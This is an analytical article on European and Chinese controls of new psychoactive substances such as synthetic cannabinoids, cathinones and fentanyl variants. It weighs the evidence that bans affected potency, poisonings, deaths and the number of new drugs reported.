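European countries reported 27 new cannabinoids in 2025, and 16 of them were semi-synthetic. The other 11 were fully synthetic, up from two in 2024. Judging by the chemical names EUDA publishes, nine of the 11 have the same core as MDMB-4en-PINACA, so they probably fall under the Chinese ban. This suggests that their makers work outside China or don't expect to be caught there. One of the nine, MDMB-PINACA, differs from MDMB-4en-PINACA only in its tail. Denmark reported it in July 2025, and in September it was linked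 to an outbreak of poisonings in Czechia, where sellers had put it in "legal high" products.

The growth of semi-synthetic cannabinoids had little to do with China's ban, though they may have won some customers who could no longer buy the older products. In 2021 EMCDDA thought that compounds more like THC might not attract makers because they were complicated and expensive to make. The surplus of hemp-derived CBD in the United States then made some THC-like compounds cheap.

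### Was each successor more toxic?

Couceiro, Luzio and colleagues (2021) titled their paper *Toxicity of synthetic cannabinoids is increasing along with the regulatory measures*. Testing this claim requires separating a compound's potency from the amount in the product, because a large dose of a weak drug can do as much harm as a small dose of a strong one.

Laboratories measure potency in several ways. A binding test shows how tightly a compound attaches to the receptor. An activation test shows how much of the compound is needed to switch the receptor on and how strong the response can become. THC produces only a partial response, reaching at most 61% of the effect of a reference compound in one laboratory, whereas many synthetic cannabinoids produce the full effect. Researchers also train animals to press one lever after a dose of THC and another after a placebo, then see which lever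 they press after a dose of the new drug.

All these tests agree that most synthetic cannabinoids are stronger than THC. They provide much less support for a steady rise from one generation to the next:

- JWH-018, JWH-122 and JWH-210 are about 5, 60 and 82 times as strong as THC, according to *Toxicity of Synthetic Cannabinoids in K2/Spice*. All three come from Huffman's early research series.
- AMB-FUBINACA, the drug in a New York poisoning of 2016, is about 80 times as potent as THC in common tests, according to *Characterisation of AMB-FUBINACA metabolism and CB1-mediated activity of its acid metabolite*.
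- MDMB-4en-PINACA, which became common in 2020, is about three times as potent as JWH-018, according to the review of poisonings during the pandemic.

These numbers come from different tests, so they shouldn't be taken at face value. If they were, they would show a big rise from JWH-018 to AMB-FUBINACA and then a fall, and JWH-210 would be level with a compound that became notorious years later. EMCDDA collected eight published measurements of how tightly THC binds to the receptor, and the highest was about 20 times the lowest. AMB-FUBINACA binds at about 1.9 nanomolar (a lower number means tighter binding), which is between two and 42 times as tightly as THC, depending on which THC measurement one uses.

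*A critical assessment of the abuse, dependence and associated safety risks* has better evidence, from animal tests, on some later compounds. It calls the increase in potency of some of them over THC "staggering". This supports the view that later synthetic cannabinoids are much stronger than cannabis, but showing that bans made them stronger would require comparing each compound with the one it replaced.

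### The poisoning studies

Mass poisonings are the most visible harm, but the studies of them were meant to help doctors and health officials respond, not to compare drugs. *Severe Illness Associated with Synthetic Cannabinoid Use* (Drenzek, Geller and colleagues, 2013) describes an outbreak in Brunswick, Georgia. After a poison centre heard about eight patients at one emergency department, health officials searched recent medical records and found 22 cases between 22 August and 9 September 2013. Thirteen patients had a racing heart and 13 had high blood sugar. Seven were confused, seven aggressive, and seven drowsy or unresponsive, and three had seizures.

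In New York in 2016, AMB-FUBINACA poisoned 33 people in what the local press called a "zombie outbreak". *Overview of Synthetic Cannabinoids ADB-FUBINACA and AMB-FUBINACA* describes one patient who was extremely lethargic and reacted only to touch, but had no seizures or racing heart. The compound was also associated with at least 64 deaths in Auckland between 2017 and 2019.

The Auckland deaths are the strongest evidence against judging a drug by its potency alone. Products sold in New Zealand averaged 59 mg of AMB-FUBINACA per gram, compared with 16 mg per gram in the New York samples. The *Overview* considers the higher concentration the probable reason for the high number of deaths. The molecule was the same in both places, so its potency cannot explain the difference in deaths.

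The dose in synthetic cannabinoid products is hard to control. Makers dissolve the powder and spray it on herbs, or mix the powder with the herbs, and have to guess how much to use. The drug can then collect in clumps, so that one cigarette from a packet contains far more than another. Mistakes are more dangerous with more potent compounds, but doses were hard to control in the first generation too. EMCDDA notes that people were linking Spice products to numerous poisonings by 2008.

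Case counts also have limits. In August 2018 Connecticut's health department learned from media reports that several people had been found unresponsive in a city park in New Haven County. It then used near-real-time records of emergency visits to judge the size of the outbreak (Jones, Soto and colleagues, 2020, *Notes from the Field*). Such records show how many people needed treatment but not how many took the drug without needing any, so they can't be used alone to calculate the risk per dose. A bigger outbreak may only mean that more people bought the product.

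The pandemic review counted 12 poisonings and seven deaths involving MDMB-4en-PINACA in 2020, but six of those cases also involved other synthetic cannabinoids. In June 2024 Hungary reported 30 non-fatal poisonings from gummies containing two potent semi-synthetic cannabinoids, so drugs that resemble THC aren't necessarily mild.

This evidence does not prove that each ban brought a more toxic successor. Synthetic cannabinoids are more dangerous than cannabis, and some later ones were probably more potent than JWH-018. But the published figures don't show an increase with each replacement, and dose seems to explain the clearest difference in deaths.

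### Three explanations for rising potency

If potency did rise overall, bans are one possible cause. When a government bans a compound, sellers have to hide it or replace it. A potent drug is easier to hide because a smaller packet contains the same number of doses, and makers who need a replacement can pick something stronger. If bans are the main cause, potency should jump soon after them and change little in years and places without them.

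Shipping costs could also push makers toward more potent drugs, even without a ban. A kilogram of a drug ten times as potent makes about ten times as many doses and costs the same to post from China. If shipping costs are the cause, potency should rise steadily, even while the drugs are legal and sold openly, and it should matter less to makers who sell close to home. Prisons complicate the comparison, because people there want drugs strong enough to fit on a sheet of paper, regardless of which drugs are banned.

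The third explanation is chance. Makers picked from compounds that researchers had already published, and JWH-018 happened to be the first to become famous. If it was among the weaker candidates, as the figures for JWH-122 and JWH-210 suggest, almost any replacement would have been stronger, so potency would rise after the first ban and then level off. The published figures fit this pattern fairly well but are too inconsistent to establish it.

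In a better test, one laboratory would use the same method to measure the potency of every compound that reached the market and a sample of the published compounds that makers passed over. If the drugs on sale were no stronger than the rest, chance would be enough to explain the makers' choices. If they were stronger, researchers could compare when each one spread with the dates of the bans, particularly in China, where makers chose what to produce. Data from the years when shops sold Spice openly would help to separate the effect of shipping costs from that of the need to hide the drugs.

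The move of production to Europe may offer another test of the shipping explanation. If postage from China was driving potency up, makers in Greece or the Netherlands have less reason to keep increasing it. So far they seem to have chosen MDMB-4en-PINACA, which had already been supplied from China, over anything stronger. That fits the shipping explanation, but makers may also prefer a drug they already know how to make and sell.

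## What does a class-wide ban change?

A class-wide ban makes a drug harder to replace because the maker has to leave the chemical family the ban describes. Published research on close relatives of the old drug is less help, the ingredients and equipment may have to change, and the maker knows less about what the new drug will do. It may turn out to be weak, expensive to produce or unpleasant to take, which may be one reason the OXIZIDs never caught on in Europe.

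A maker can still switch to a different family, find a gap in the wording or work from a country without the ban. EUDA thinks the recent rise in reports of orphines, a different family from nitazenes, is probably linked to China's July 2025 ban on nitazenes as a class. Gaps arise because a ban's description of a class has to state exactly what it covers. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* describes two synthetic cannabinoids, found by British laboratories in post-mortem samples, that the Chinese description misses. One lacks a part that the description requires, and the other's parts are joined differently.

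Looser wording would close such gaps but leave more room for dispute in court. Norway used to control "derivatives" of listed drugs, but in 2013 it replaced the word with precise descriptions because it had proved unclear in prosecutions, according to EUDA's *Perspectives on drugs*.

Reuter and Pardo (2016), in *Can new psychoactive substances be regulated effectively?*, divide buyers into those who want a legal substitute for a banned drug, a drug that tests will miss, or a new experience. They argue that even a total ban reduces only the demand for a legal substitute.

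### Mephedrone, 3-MMC, 2-MMC and NEP

Synthetic cathinones show how small a change can be. Mephedrone is also called 4-MMC, and the number gives the position of one small group of atoms on the molecule's ring. In 3-MMC and 2-MMC the same group sits elsewhere. The Netherlands banned 4-MMC in 2012 and 3-MMC in 2021, and sellers then offered 2-MMC and another relative, 3-CMC, according to Maastricht University's *Does the ban on designer drugs in the Netherlands work?*

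Peter Jansen, a drugs expert with the Dutch police, told NL Times that the effects stay the same after such a swap. This is roughly right, since *Appearance of 2-MMC and 3-MMC on the illicit drug market* found that the two drugs resemble mephedrone but wear off sooner, which may increase craving and lead people to take more doses.

A law can block this workaround without banning the whole family. Finland's definition of a drug includes compounds that differ from a listed one only in the position of a group, so listing mephedrone there would also cover 3-MMC and 2-MMC. It would not cover 3-CMC or N-ethylnorpentedrone (NEP), whose molecular formulas differ from mephedrone's.

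Many customers bought NEP without knowing it. EUDA found that sellers were passing it off as 3-MMC in 2025, which caused poisonings. In January 2026, the EU controlled NEP by name, along with two other cathinones, 2-MMC and 4-BMC. According to EUDA's *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs*, member states had until 12 July to change their laws, which was 14 months after the risk assessments.

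The trade has grown in the meantime. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that EU seizures of drugs such as 4-MMC and 3-CMC rose from 4.5 to 37 tonnes in two years. In 2024, seizures and imports of synthetic cathinones came to 48.5 tonnes, though this may not be directly comparable with the earlier total because it includes imports. India is an important source. EUDA also describes significant production in Europe, particularly in Poland, where police seized 185 kg of 4-CMC at one site in Pyskowice in 2024. More sites are now making alpha-PVP, a potent cathinone that can cause paranoia and psychosis.

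Much of this trade is in drugs that governments listed long ago, so redesign can't explain all of it. In the Dutch case, use of 3-MMC among people aged 16 to 35 who go out at night rose almost fourfold in two years, and in 2022, the year after the ban, 33.7% reported taking it in the past year. The number of people seeking treatment for it rose from 33 in 2021 to 330 in 2023. Toine Pieters, a pharmacologist at Utrecht University, blamed the low price and weak enforcement, since most investigators were working on cocaine and methamphetamine (NL Times' *More "at risk" young people using designer drug 3-MMC despite 2021 ban* (2024)). A class-wide ban in 2021 would have changed little for 3-MMC, because the drug was listed that year anyway.

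Mephedrone also kept appearing in British deaths after Britain controlled it in 2010. The study of British deaths counted 25 to 34 detections in every year from 2011 to 2015, then seven in 2016. China's listing of mephedrone in October 2015 is a more likely cause of the fall than Britain's blanket ban of May 2016, which did not apply to drugs already controlled under the older law. The ban may still have helped by closing the shops. The study's evidence is the timing, which cannot prove either explanation.

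### The Dutch ban of July 2025

The Netherlands rejected group descriptions in 2012 because it was hard to write one that caught the target drugs without restricting substances with legitimate uses. But the Senate approved them in January 2025 (NL Times' *Senate agrees with proposal, designer drugs to be banned from July 1* (2025)), and a new List IA took effect on 1 July. The list covers three groups: synthetic cannabinoids, fentanyl variants, and a family of stimulants that includes the cathinones and relatives of MDMA. The aim was to let investigators act faster against production, trafficking and possession, according to Government of the Netherlands' *New justice and security laws as of 1 July 2025* (2025).

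The first effects were on web shops. RNWB, a Dutch shop that for years listed 2-MMC alongside beer and chardonnay and delivered it by courier day and night, is now offline, as are many others. But the ban was not the only pressure on them. Some closed after the uproar over Funcaps, a web shop whose customers may have died after taking its products. A Belgian court has convicted its owners.

Maastricht University also describes sellers who stayed in business. Before earlier bans took effect, shops advertised the affected drugs at special prices. After the class-wide ban, some sites seem to have moved to a slightly different address, for example by replacing .nl with .org. One posted a notice headed "Life after ban", telling customers it was looking for new research chemicals and expanding into other markets. Changing the address is a way to evade enforcement, but looking for new products is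 redesign, which the law permits as long as the products fall outside the three groups.

This evidence comes from a few sites and includes no figures for use, price or seizures. Still, Dutch sellers who trade openly seem to follow the list closely, as the German web shops do. It is harder to see where their customers go afterwards.

### Class-wide and blanket laws in Europe

Britain and Ireland had tight group descriptions in their drug laws for years before the recent trade began. Between 2009 and 2015, Luxembourg, Italy, Cyprus, Lithuania, Denmark, France, Norway, Croatia and Turkey adopted them for at least one drug family. France covered the cathinones in 2012, thirteen years before the Netherlands did.

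Ireland (2010), Romania (2011) and Britain (2016) went further and banned the unauthorised supply of psychoactive substances without naming each one. Sweden took a milder approach in 2011, letting police and customs confiscate harmful intoxicants without punishing anyone. Swedish prosecutors had ordered the destruction of more than 5,200 consignments by about 2016. At least eight countries used their medicines laws against sellers until the European Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that those laws did not apply.

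Countries could close shops selling new drugs without a class-wide ban. Poland closed 1,200 in October 2010 under consumer safety law, with 3,500 inspections in one weekend. EUDA now sees the most significant cathinone production in Poland. Ireland's head shops, which sold drug paraphernalia and "legal highs", disappeared after its blanket ban, and the number of people in treatment for new drugs fell from 2011 to 2012. Yet in a small Europe-wide survey, 22% of Irish people aged 15 to 24 said they had used such drugs, against an average of 8%, though the survey cannot show what the Irish figure would have been without the law.

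Researchers have evaluated the effects more fully in Britain and Germany. Germany's New Psychoactive Substances Act of November 2016 bans families of drugs, each defined by a chemical core and a set of modifications to it. Supply is a crime, but buying or possessing the drugs for personal use is not. The list had grown to seven families by 2023, and an amendment in December 2025 extended the law again. A class-wide law therefore also needs updating, but a single amendment can cover many drugs.

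van Amsterdam, Burgess and van den Brink (2023), in *Legal Approaches to New Psychoactive Substances*, collected these surveys of use from before and after the two laws:

| Group surveyed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, ages 16–54 | 0.9% (2014/15) | 0.4% (2021/22) |
| England and Wales, ages 16–24 | 2.8% (2014/15) | 0.9% (2021/22) |
| Scotland, adults | 0.39% (2014/15) | 0.26% (2019/20) |
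| Germany, ages 18–64 | 0.9% (2015) | 0.9% (2018) |
| Germany, ages 12–25 | 0.0% (2015) | 0.3–1.5% (2019) |

In Britain, open sale mostly ended. In 2013 the country had about 250 head shops and 100 to 150 online sellers. After May 2016, most of the shops stopped selling the drugs visibly, and many websites closed or stopped supplying Britain. Some people still bought from shops and websites, and more bought from street dealers. Reported use fell by more than half in England and Wales, but the two surveys were seven years apart and the second followed the pandemic, so the Act may not explain the whole drop.

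In the German figures, use stayed flat among adults and rose among young people. The rise is doubtful because the 2015 rate for young people was exactly zero, which is hard to believe when 0.9% of adults were using the drugs. For *Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level*, Kühnl, Aydin and colleagues (2022) interviewed 193 users, addiction workers and law enforcement officers. Most welcomed the decision not to punish users but saw little practical change for users. The law did affect the market, and users reported worse quality. Some cut down, while others turned to riskier drugs or habits.

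### Do the laws harm users?

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that the disadvantages of class-wide laws, which they take to include the German Act and Britain's blanket ban, outweigh the advantages. They accept that these laws let police act against a new drug without waiting for a risk assessment. But they argue that the laws do little to reduce use, push sales towards criminals and may leave vulnerable people worse off.

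In one German evaluation, street dealers' share of the trade in new drugs rose from 15% in 2016 to 72% in 2019. In a separate survey of 663 German users, only 6% still used head shops, but 61% bought online, so the two samples clearly differ. In Britain, organised crime groups that dealt in older drugs began to supply new ones too.

The paper's evidence on vulnerable groups is weaker. Positive drug tests in British prisons rose from 9.3% to 21.3% in a year, but only the later figure included new psychoactive substances. It shows that these drugs were common in prisons, but not whether the Act made them more common. The paper also reports a sharp rise in homeless people in treatment, but only their share of patients rose, from 32% in 2015/16 to 41.9% in 2021/22. The total number of patients fell from 2,042 to 1,186, so the number with housing problems fell from about 650 to about 500.

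The critics' most serious evidence against the Act is the rise in deaths. In Scotland, deaths involving new psychoactive substances rose from 74 in 2015 to 825 in 2021. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, they increased by 222% in the three years after the Act compared with the three years before it, while other drug deaths rose by 8%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues are cautious about the cause. About 65% of the Scottish deaths involved unlicensed sedatives ("street benzos") taken with opioids, and doctors had begun to prescribe fewer sedatives before the Act. In Germany, whose law dates from the same year as the British Act, the share of drug deaths involving new substances fell from 5.7% to 1.4% between 2016 and 2019. The British Act did not prevent the deaths, but these figures don't show that it caused them.

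A related argument is that bans send people back to older and more dangerous drugs. The study of British deaths suggests that stimulant users returned to cocaine after 2016. Some probably did, but this explains little of the rise in cocaine detections. Detections of new stimulants fell from 114 in 2015 to about 40 a year, while detections of cocaine rose from 502 to 1,779 by 2022. Cocaine detections had also more than doubled between 2011 and 2015, when new stimulants were still on open sale.

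The British government's 2018 review concluded that the Act had ended open sale and largely achieved its other aims, including reducing use and harm. It acknowledged that nobody knew how many users had moved to other drugs, so it could not say whether drug harm had fallen overall. Reuter and Pardo had doubts about the British ban but make a more general case for a total ban. They argue that each new drug carries some risk of becoming popular and addictive, or of poisoning its first users, so a law that discourages makers from launching new drugs lowers the risk even if total use stays the same.

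They doubted the blanket ban's definition of a psychoactive substance. No biochemical test can settle whether a substance is psychoactive, and the definition covered laughing gas, which the government's advisers did not think harmful enough to list. A class-wide ban avoids the testing problem because a laboratory can compare a molecule with the description. But both kinds of law can discourage research. *Banning Psychoactive Substances* (2015), an editorial on the British bill, warned that the bill could hold back psychiatric drug development, and van Amsterdam and colleagues cite interviews indicating that the threat of prosecution deterred scientists despite research exemptions.

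The critics would rather keep listing drugs by name, with quick bans for the few that prove dangerous. They cite a comparison of ten European countries between 2008 and 2019, which found no legal approach particularly effective but rated individual listing the best at preventing use, at least in the short term. Such comparisons are hard to interpret, because countries with the worst problems may be the most likely to pass broad laws. Listing by name also depends on governments acting in time. The Netherlands banned 3-MMC nine years after it banned mephedrone, when 3-MMC was already spreading quickly through Dutch nightlife.

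## Why did fewer new drugs appear after 2015?

In 2014 and 2015, European countries reported about 100 drugs a year that nobody had reported in Europe before. From 2017 to 2022 they reported about half as many. Several European governments had passed class-wide laws by then, and China, the main source of new drugs, had added 116 substances to its control list in October 2015. These measures may explain the fall, but other things changed in the same years, and the number of drugs on sale did not go down.

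The yearly figures come from the EU Early Warning System, and EUDA publishes them by drug family. The cannabinoids in this table include semi-synthetic ones.

| Year | All first reports | Cannabinoids | Cathinones | Opioids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 2010 | 41 | 11 | 14 | 0 |
| 2011 | 48 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| 2012 | 74 | 31 | 4 | 3 |
| 2013 | 81 | 29 | 8 | 4 |
| 2014 | 101 | 30 | 31 | 4 |
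| 2015 | 98 | 24 | 26 | 4 |
| 2016 | 66 | 11 | 14 | 9 |
| 2017 | 51 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| 2018 | 55 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| 2019 | 53 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 2020 | 46 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| 2021 | 52 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| 2022 | 41 | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| 2023 | 26 | 9 | 3 | 7 |

The yearly total of new drugs never exceeded 14 between 2005 and 2008. EMCDDA and Europol put the average for 2016 to 2022 at 50 a year. After the 2023 low, the total recovered to 47 in 2024, which EUDA described as close to the usual level, and to 50 in 2025.

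The number of new drugs fell by 32 in 2016, and cannabinoids and cathinones accounted for 25 of that drop. In 2023 it fell by 15, and new cannabinoids fell by the same amount, while small gains and losses in the other families cancelled out. But after 2015, the number of new opioids more than tripled in two years.

UNODC keeps a similar count for the whole world. First reports fell from 137 in 2015 to 72 in 2016 (UNODC, *An abating innovation hype for NPS?*, 2018). They fell from 87 in 2021 to 44 in 2022 (UNODC, *Number of NPS reported for the first time, at 10-years low*, 2023) and stayed at 44 in 2023. They then rose to 101 in 2024 (UNODC, *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024*, 2025), a figure that UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) raised to 118. Like Europe's count, the world count dropped sharply in 2016, but it later recovered more strongly.

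### What a first report measures

A first report means that a laboratory has identified a substance and its government has notified the EU agency of it for the first time. Each substance counts once, in the year of the notification, no matter how much of it police found.

The count therefore does not measure how many drugs were invented each year. HHC was added in 2022, though chemists had known of it for decades, and the 2025 additions include medetomidine, a veterinary sedative. The count also does not measure sales or the number of users.

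The number of new drugs reported also depends on which countries are looking for them. In EUDA's published list of 2025 notifications, Germany reported 20 of the 50 substances and Sweden 11. Fifteen EU countries reported none, including the Netherlands and Spain, the two member states that had seized the most new drugs by weight in 2022. Seven of the 50 notifications are dated 18 or 19 December, so a two-week delay would have moved them into the 2026 count.

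The UN count has the same weakness on a larger scale. UNODC's *First reported NPS in 2023 show strong increase in synthetic opioids* (2024) gave a preliminary count of 31 substances first reported in 2023, based on reports from 16 countries. UNODC's *Number of NPS reported for the first time at lowest level* (2024) put the count at 44, based on reports from 34 countries and territories by October 2024. UN figures for recent years therefore tend to be too low at first, and a fall in the latest year may shrink as more countries report.

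### Possible causes

Researchers and officials have suggested several reasons for the fall, and others follow from how the market works. Each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Class-wide laws in Europe | A gradual fall as more countries adopt them, mainly in the families they cover and mainly in Europe |
| China's listing of 116 substances | A sudden fall from the end of 2015, in Europe and elsewhere, mainly in the families on the list |
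| Closing of shops | A fall after the closures, mainly in products sold as "legal highs" |
| A market settled on a few products | Fewer new drugs while established ones sell as well as before, and a burst of new ones when a popular drug becomes scarce |
| Exhausted chemical options | A slow and lasting decline, starting in the oldest families |
| Changes in laboratory reporting | A fall in reports of older drugs as well as new ones |

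The decline may have more than one cause, and one cause can strengthen another. EUDA's *The changing face of new psychoactive substances*, written when only the 2016 decline was known, suggested that shop closures and the number of new drugs were linked. Street dealers who also sell cocaine and heroin care less than shops do about whether a drug is legal, so when sales move from shops to these dealers, makers have less reason to keep inventing legal drugs.

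### European laws and shop closures

The timing of the European laws fits poorly with the idea that they caused the fall. Nine countries adopted group descriptions between 2009 and 2015, while the number of first reports rose from 21 to 98. Ireland and Poland closed their shops in 2010, but the count nearly doubled that year and kept rising for another four. Britain's blanket ban took effect at the end of May 2016. Germany's law followed in November, too late to explain most of that year's fall.

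A single national law could hardly reduce the EU total, because a drug enters the count as soon as one member state reports it. A maker shut out of Britain could still sell in Spain. To reduce it, the laws would have to discourage makers from launching drugs anywhere in Europe, which may have required several large markets to close. By late 2017, 12 EU countries had laws that punished the supply of new drugs but not their possession, according to Hughes's presentation for EUDA, *NPS control in national laws across Europe* (2025). Hughes estimates that a government needs months to update a list, while suppliers need only weeks to prepare a replacement.

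The UN figures suggest that causes outside Europe also contributed to the fall. The world count fell by 65 in 2016, and Europe's fall of 32 would explain only about half of that, even if every one of those drugs was also new to the UN. But the comparison is rough, because UNODC later gave 175 as the highest number in any one year and so may have revised its older figures since 2018.

### China's list of October 2015

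China's action fits the date and the worldwide fall, but it is a surprising cause because it listed drugs by name. Makers normally respond to such a listing by launching a variant, so 116 new entries should have led to more new drugs. New opioids did increase, from four in 2015 to nine in 2016 and 13 in 2017, but new cannabinoids and cathinones fell by about half in one year.

Fewer new drugs may have appeared because the list was so long. It named more substances than Europe had reported for the first time in any single year, so it probably included many of the likely substitutes as well as the drugs they would have replaced. This made unlisted replacements harder to find, much as a class-wide ban does. The Chinese authorities also issued general rules on drugs without medical use at the same time, which may have led chemical companies to expect more listings. Both explanations are conjecture,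 since nobody has published evidence of how the companies made their decisions.

If the list cut supply, the effect was not immediate everywhere. EU seizures of cathinones rose in 2016 before they began to fall, perhaps because dealers were still selling old stock.

### The study of British deaths

*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* is the most direct attempt to compare Chinese controls with British ones. Researchers at King's College London and the National Programme on Substance Use Mortality used the programme's records of drug-related deaths in England, Wales, Northern Ireland, the Isle of Man and the Channel Islands. Over 85% of coroners in these places, the officials who investigate unexplained deaths, voluntarily report to the programme. The records include every drug that laboratories find in the body, apart from caffeine and nicotine.

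The team studied deaths between 2007 and 2022 in which a laboratory had found an opioid, a stimulant or a cannabinoid. They classed drugs that were under international control before 2007 as "classical", and sorted the rest by whether and when China had controlled them. They then compared yearly detections with the dates of the British, Chinese and UN controls. One death can count several times, because many people had taken more than one drug.

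Classical drugs made up most detections in every class. From 2013 to 2022, new opioids accounted for 254 of 24,662 opioid detections, or 1%. New stimulants accounted for 927 detections over the whole period, or 6% of all stimulant detections. The 488 detections of synthetic cannabinoids involved 30 compounds, and none occurred before 2012.

The King's College team found that Britain usually controlled a drug before China did, but detections tended to fall only after China controlled it. Of the 116 substances that China listed in October 2015, 30 were stimulants that had turned up in British deaths. Britain had already controlled 22 of these under the Misuse of Drugs Act, in some cases years earlier, but the marked drop in detections came after China's listing. The team conclude that laws in producer countries are the most effective way to reduce the supply of new drugs to Britain.

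Several drugs do not fit this pattern:

- Four fentanyl variants that China listed in 2015 stayed on the British market and peaked at 18 detections in 2017. They disappeared only in 2021. The team suggest weak enforcement in China, production elsewhere or old stock in Britain, but have no direct evidence for any of these.
- AB-FUBINACA, a synthetic cannabinoid on the same list, did not decline with the others.
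- Alpha-PHP, a stimulant on the list, returned in 2021 with 16 detections.
- Two other stimulants declined before China acted. Detections of 4-methylethcathinone fell from 2013, although China did not control it until 2016. Those of 3-FPM fell from 2015, six years before its listing.

The study is descriptive. The team ran no statistical tests because the British, Chinese and UN controls came too close together for tests to separate their effects. Britain's blanket ban, for example, came only seven months after China's October 2015 controls, so the yearly figures cannot show the effect of each. The comparison is weaker for synthetic cannabinoids. China's 2015 list included 11 that were found in British deaths, but Britain had controlled only two of them under the Misuse of Drugs Act by then. Their decline is therefore weak evidence about whether British controls had failed.

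The Chinese controls may also look more effective than they were because they came later. New drugs often become popular and then decline without any change in the law. A country that lists a drug early, while sales are still rising, will see detections go up afterwards. A country that lists it later is more likely to act near the peak and see detections fall. The second country's law will look more effective even if neither law had any effect. The two stimulants that declined before China listed them show that a drug can decline without a Chinese control.

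The best evidence in the study comes from 2021, when China banned synthetic cannabinoids as a class. Laboratories detected them 112 times in British deaths that year and 14 times in 2022. Britain's 2016 Act had already banned the supply of all these compounds, so a new British ban can't explain the fall. Chance is also unlikely to explain such a large fall, which coincided with the shortage elsewhere in Europe.

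The counts also depend on testing, because coroners do not order a test for new drugs in every case and laboratories screen for different sets of substances. The team point out that these gaps affect the year a drug first appears more than the year it vanishes, since by then laboratories must have been able to detect it. They left out Indian laws because India controlled the drugs in question at the same time as the UN or later. Prices, policing and changes in taste could also have played a part. A comparison of patients treated for drug poisoning in London in 2016/17 and 2019/20 showed fewer cathinones and no significant change in synthetic cannabinoids, which broadly agrees with the deaths. But it began after both the Chinese list and the British ban, so it cannot separate their effects.

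The study counts how often people died with a drug in their body, while first reports count how many new drugs reached the market. These counts can move in opposite directions, as they did for synthetic cannabinoids in 2022.

### Older drugs stayed on sale

EU countries found 323 different new psychoactive substances in 2014, 406 in 2017 and 384 in 2022, according to EUDA tables. Each total includes substances that first appeared that year. If the totals include nearly all of these new arrivals, the number of older substances on the market rose from about 220 in 2014 to about 355 in 2017, while the number of new arrivals halved. In 2024 laboratories found about 400 older substances.

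New drugs have also persisted worldwide. Countries have reported about 500 or more different substances to UNODC every year since 2015. UNODC's *Record high of 688 individual NPS reported worldwide in 2024* (2025) gave the highest number at the time, and the *World Drug Report 2026* has since raised the record to 755. Of the 130 substances that countries had reported when monitoring began in 2009, about 70 were reported every year until at least 2016.

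This makes laboratory reporting an unlikely cause of the main fall. If laboratories had done less work, they should have found fewer old drugs too. They might have spent less time on unknown drugs while still testing for familiar ones, but nothing suggests that laboratories across Europe did so in the same year. Reporting better explains small year-to-year changes.

The quantity of new drugs seized in EU countries fell from 4.6 tonnes in 2015 to 2.0 tonnes in 2019. But the total reached a new record in each of the next five years, rising from 5.1 tonnes in 2020 to 30.7 in 2022 and 55 in 2024. A few large shipments of cathinones account for most of the recent totals, and the latest figures include imports as well as seizures, so the increase exaggerates the market's growth. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that controls have shrunk the trade as a whole.

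These figures fit a settled market, in which makers have little reason to risk money on an unknown drug because customers will keep buying a familiar one. Evidence from European production supports this explanation. Police dismantled 46 sites linked to new drugs between 2013 and 2016, and 110 between 2017 and 2021. Of the 47 that made cathinones in the later period, 40 made either mephedrone or 4-CMC, which had both been on the market for years. The bursts of new drugs also fit, because they came when governments restricted established drugs. New cannabinoids increased in 2021 and 2022, when China's ban made the established ones scarce, and new semi-synthetic ones multiplied as governments listed HHC.

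The evidence that makers ran out of new chemical options is strongest for cathinones. First reports of new cathinones fell almost steadily from 31 in 2014 to three in 2023, although demand was growing. Makers may have tried most of the promising variants by then, or they may have been content with the ones they had. A lack of options cannot explain why the number of new drugs of all kinds fell by a third in a single year, because options run out more gradually. It also does not fit the return of new synthetic cannabinoids in 2025, most of which were built on an old core.

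### How the EU agency's view changed

The agency's statements about the cause have become firmer. In 2017 it wrote that responses in Europe and elsewhere "may be having an impact" on the arrival of new drugs, and listed blanket bans, class-wide and analogue laws, Chinese controls and the closing of shops as possible reasons. It also warned that there was no strong sign that new drugs had become less available.

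In 2024, EUDA still wrote only that the downward trend "may reflect" restrictions on sale in Europe and controls in source countries such as China, and it described the reason for the steep fall in 2023 as unclear. EMCDDA and Europol called the reason "unclear and likely complex".

By June 2026 EUDA had dropped its earlier "may" and stated that controls in Europe and in source countries "have contributed" to the fall in first reports, particularly for the drugs they targeted, such as fentanyl variants and synthetic cannabinoids.

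The stronger wording is reasonable for those two families. China had banned each as a class, and the number of new synthetic cannabinoids fell steeply after 2022. But the agency gives no new analysis of the larger fall in 2016, and the evidence that bans caused it is still mostly timing. "Contributed" is also consistent with the possibility that a settled market may have caused much of the decline.

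The firmer judgement came after first reports of new drugs had almost doubled from their 2023 low. Without the semi-synthetic cannabinoids, whose trade had little to do with events in China, the 2025 total would have been 34, still above the 2023 total but well below that of any year from 2011 to 2022.

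## What followed China's 2019 ban on all fentanyl variants?

On 1 May 2019 China banned all fentanyl variants as a class, after several years of listing them one at a time. Chinese sellers largely stopped mailing finished fentanyl to American customers, but criminal groups in Mexico made the drug from Chinese precursors. US overdose deaths did not start to fall until 2023. In Europe, nitazenes and later orphines have largely replaced the fentanyl variants. Some of these changes had begun before the ban, so the ban can't have caused all of them.

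### Twenty-five variants, one at a time

Chinese companies began supplying synthetic opioids to the illicit US market in about 2012. Fentanyl was a controlled medicine, but a company in China could make and export a variant until the government listed it by name. China listed 25 variants between 2015 and 2019, according to TalkingDrugs' *Playing Whack-a-Mole*, a history of Chinese drug bans.

US seizures of each variant fell after China listed it. This suggests Chinese companies paid attention to the list, but not that they sold less overall, since the next variant could replace the last. New opioids kept appearing in Europe, and four of the variants China listed in 2015 turned up in British deaths for years afterward.

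Sellers could also switch to drugs outside the fentanyl family. DEA's *China Announces Scheduling Controls Of New Psychoactive Substances/fentanyl-class Substances* (2017) reports that China announced controls on four more substances in June 2017. Despite the title, none of the four is a variant of fentanyl. U-47700 and MT-45 are opioids of other types, and the other two are stimulants.

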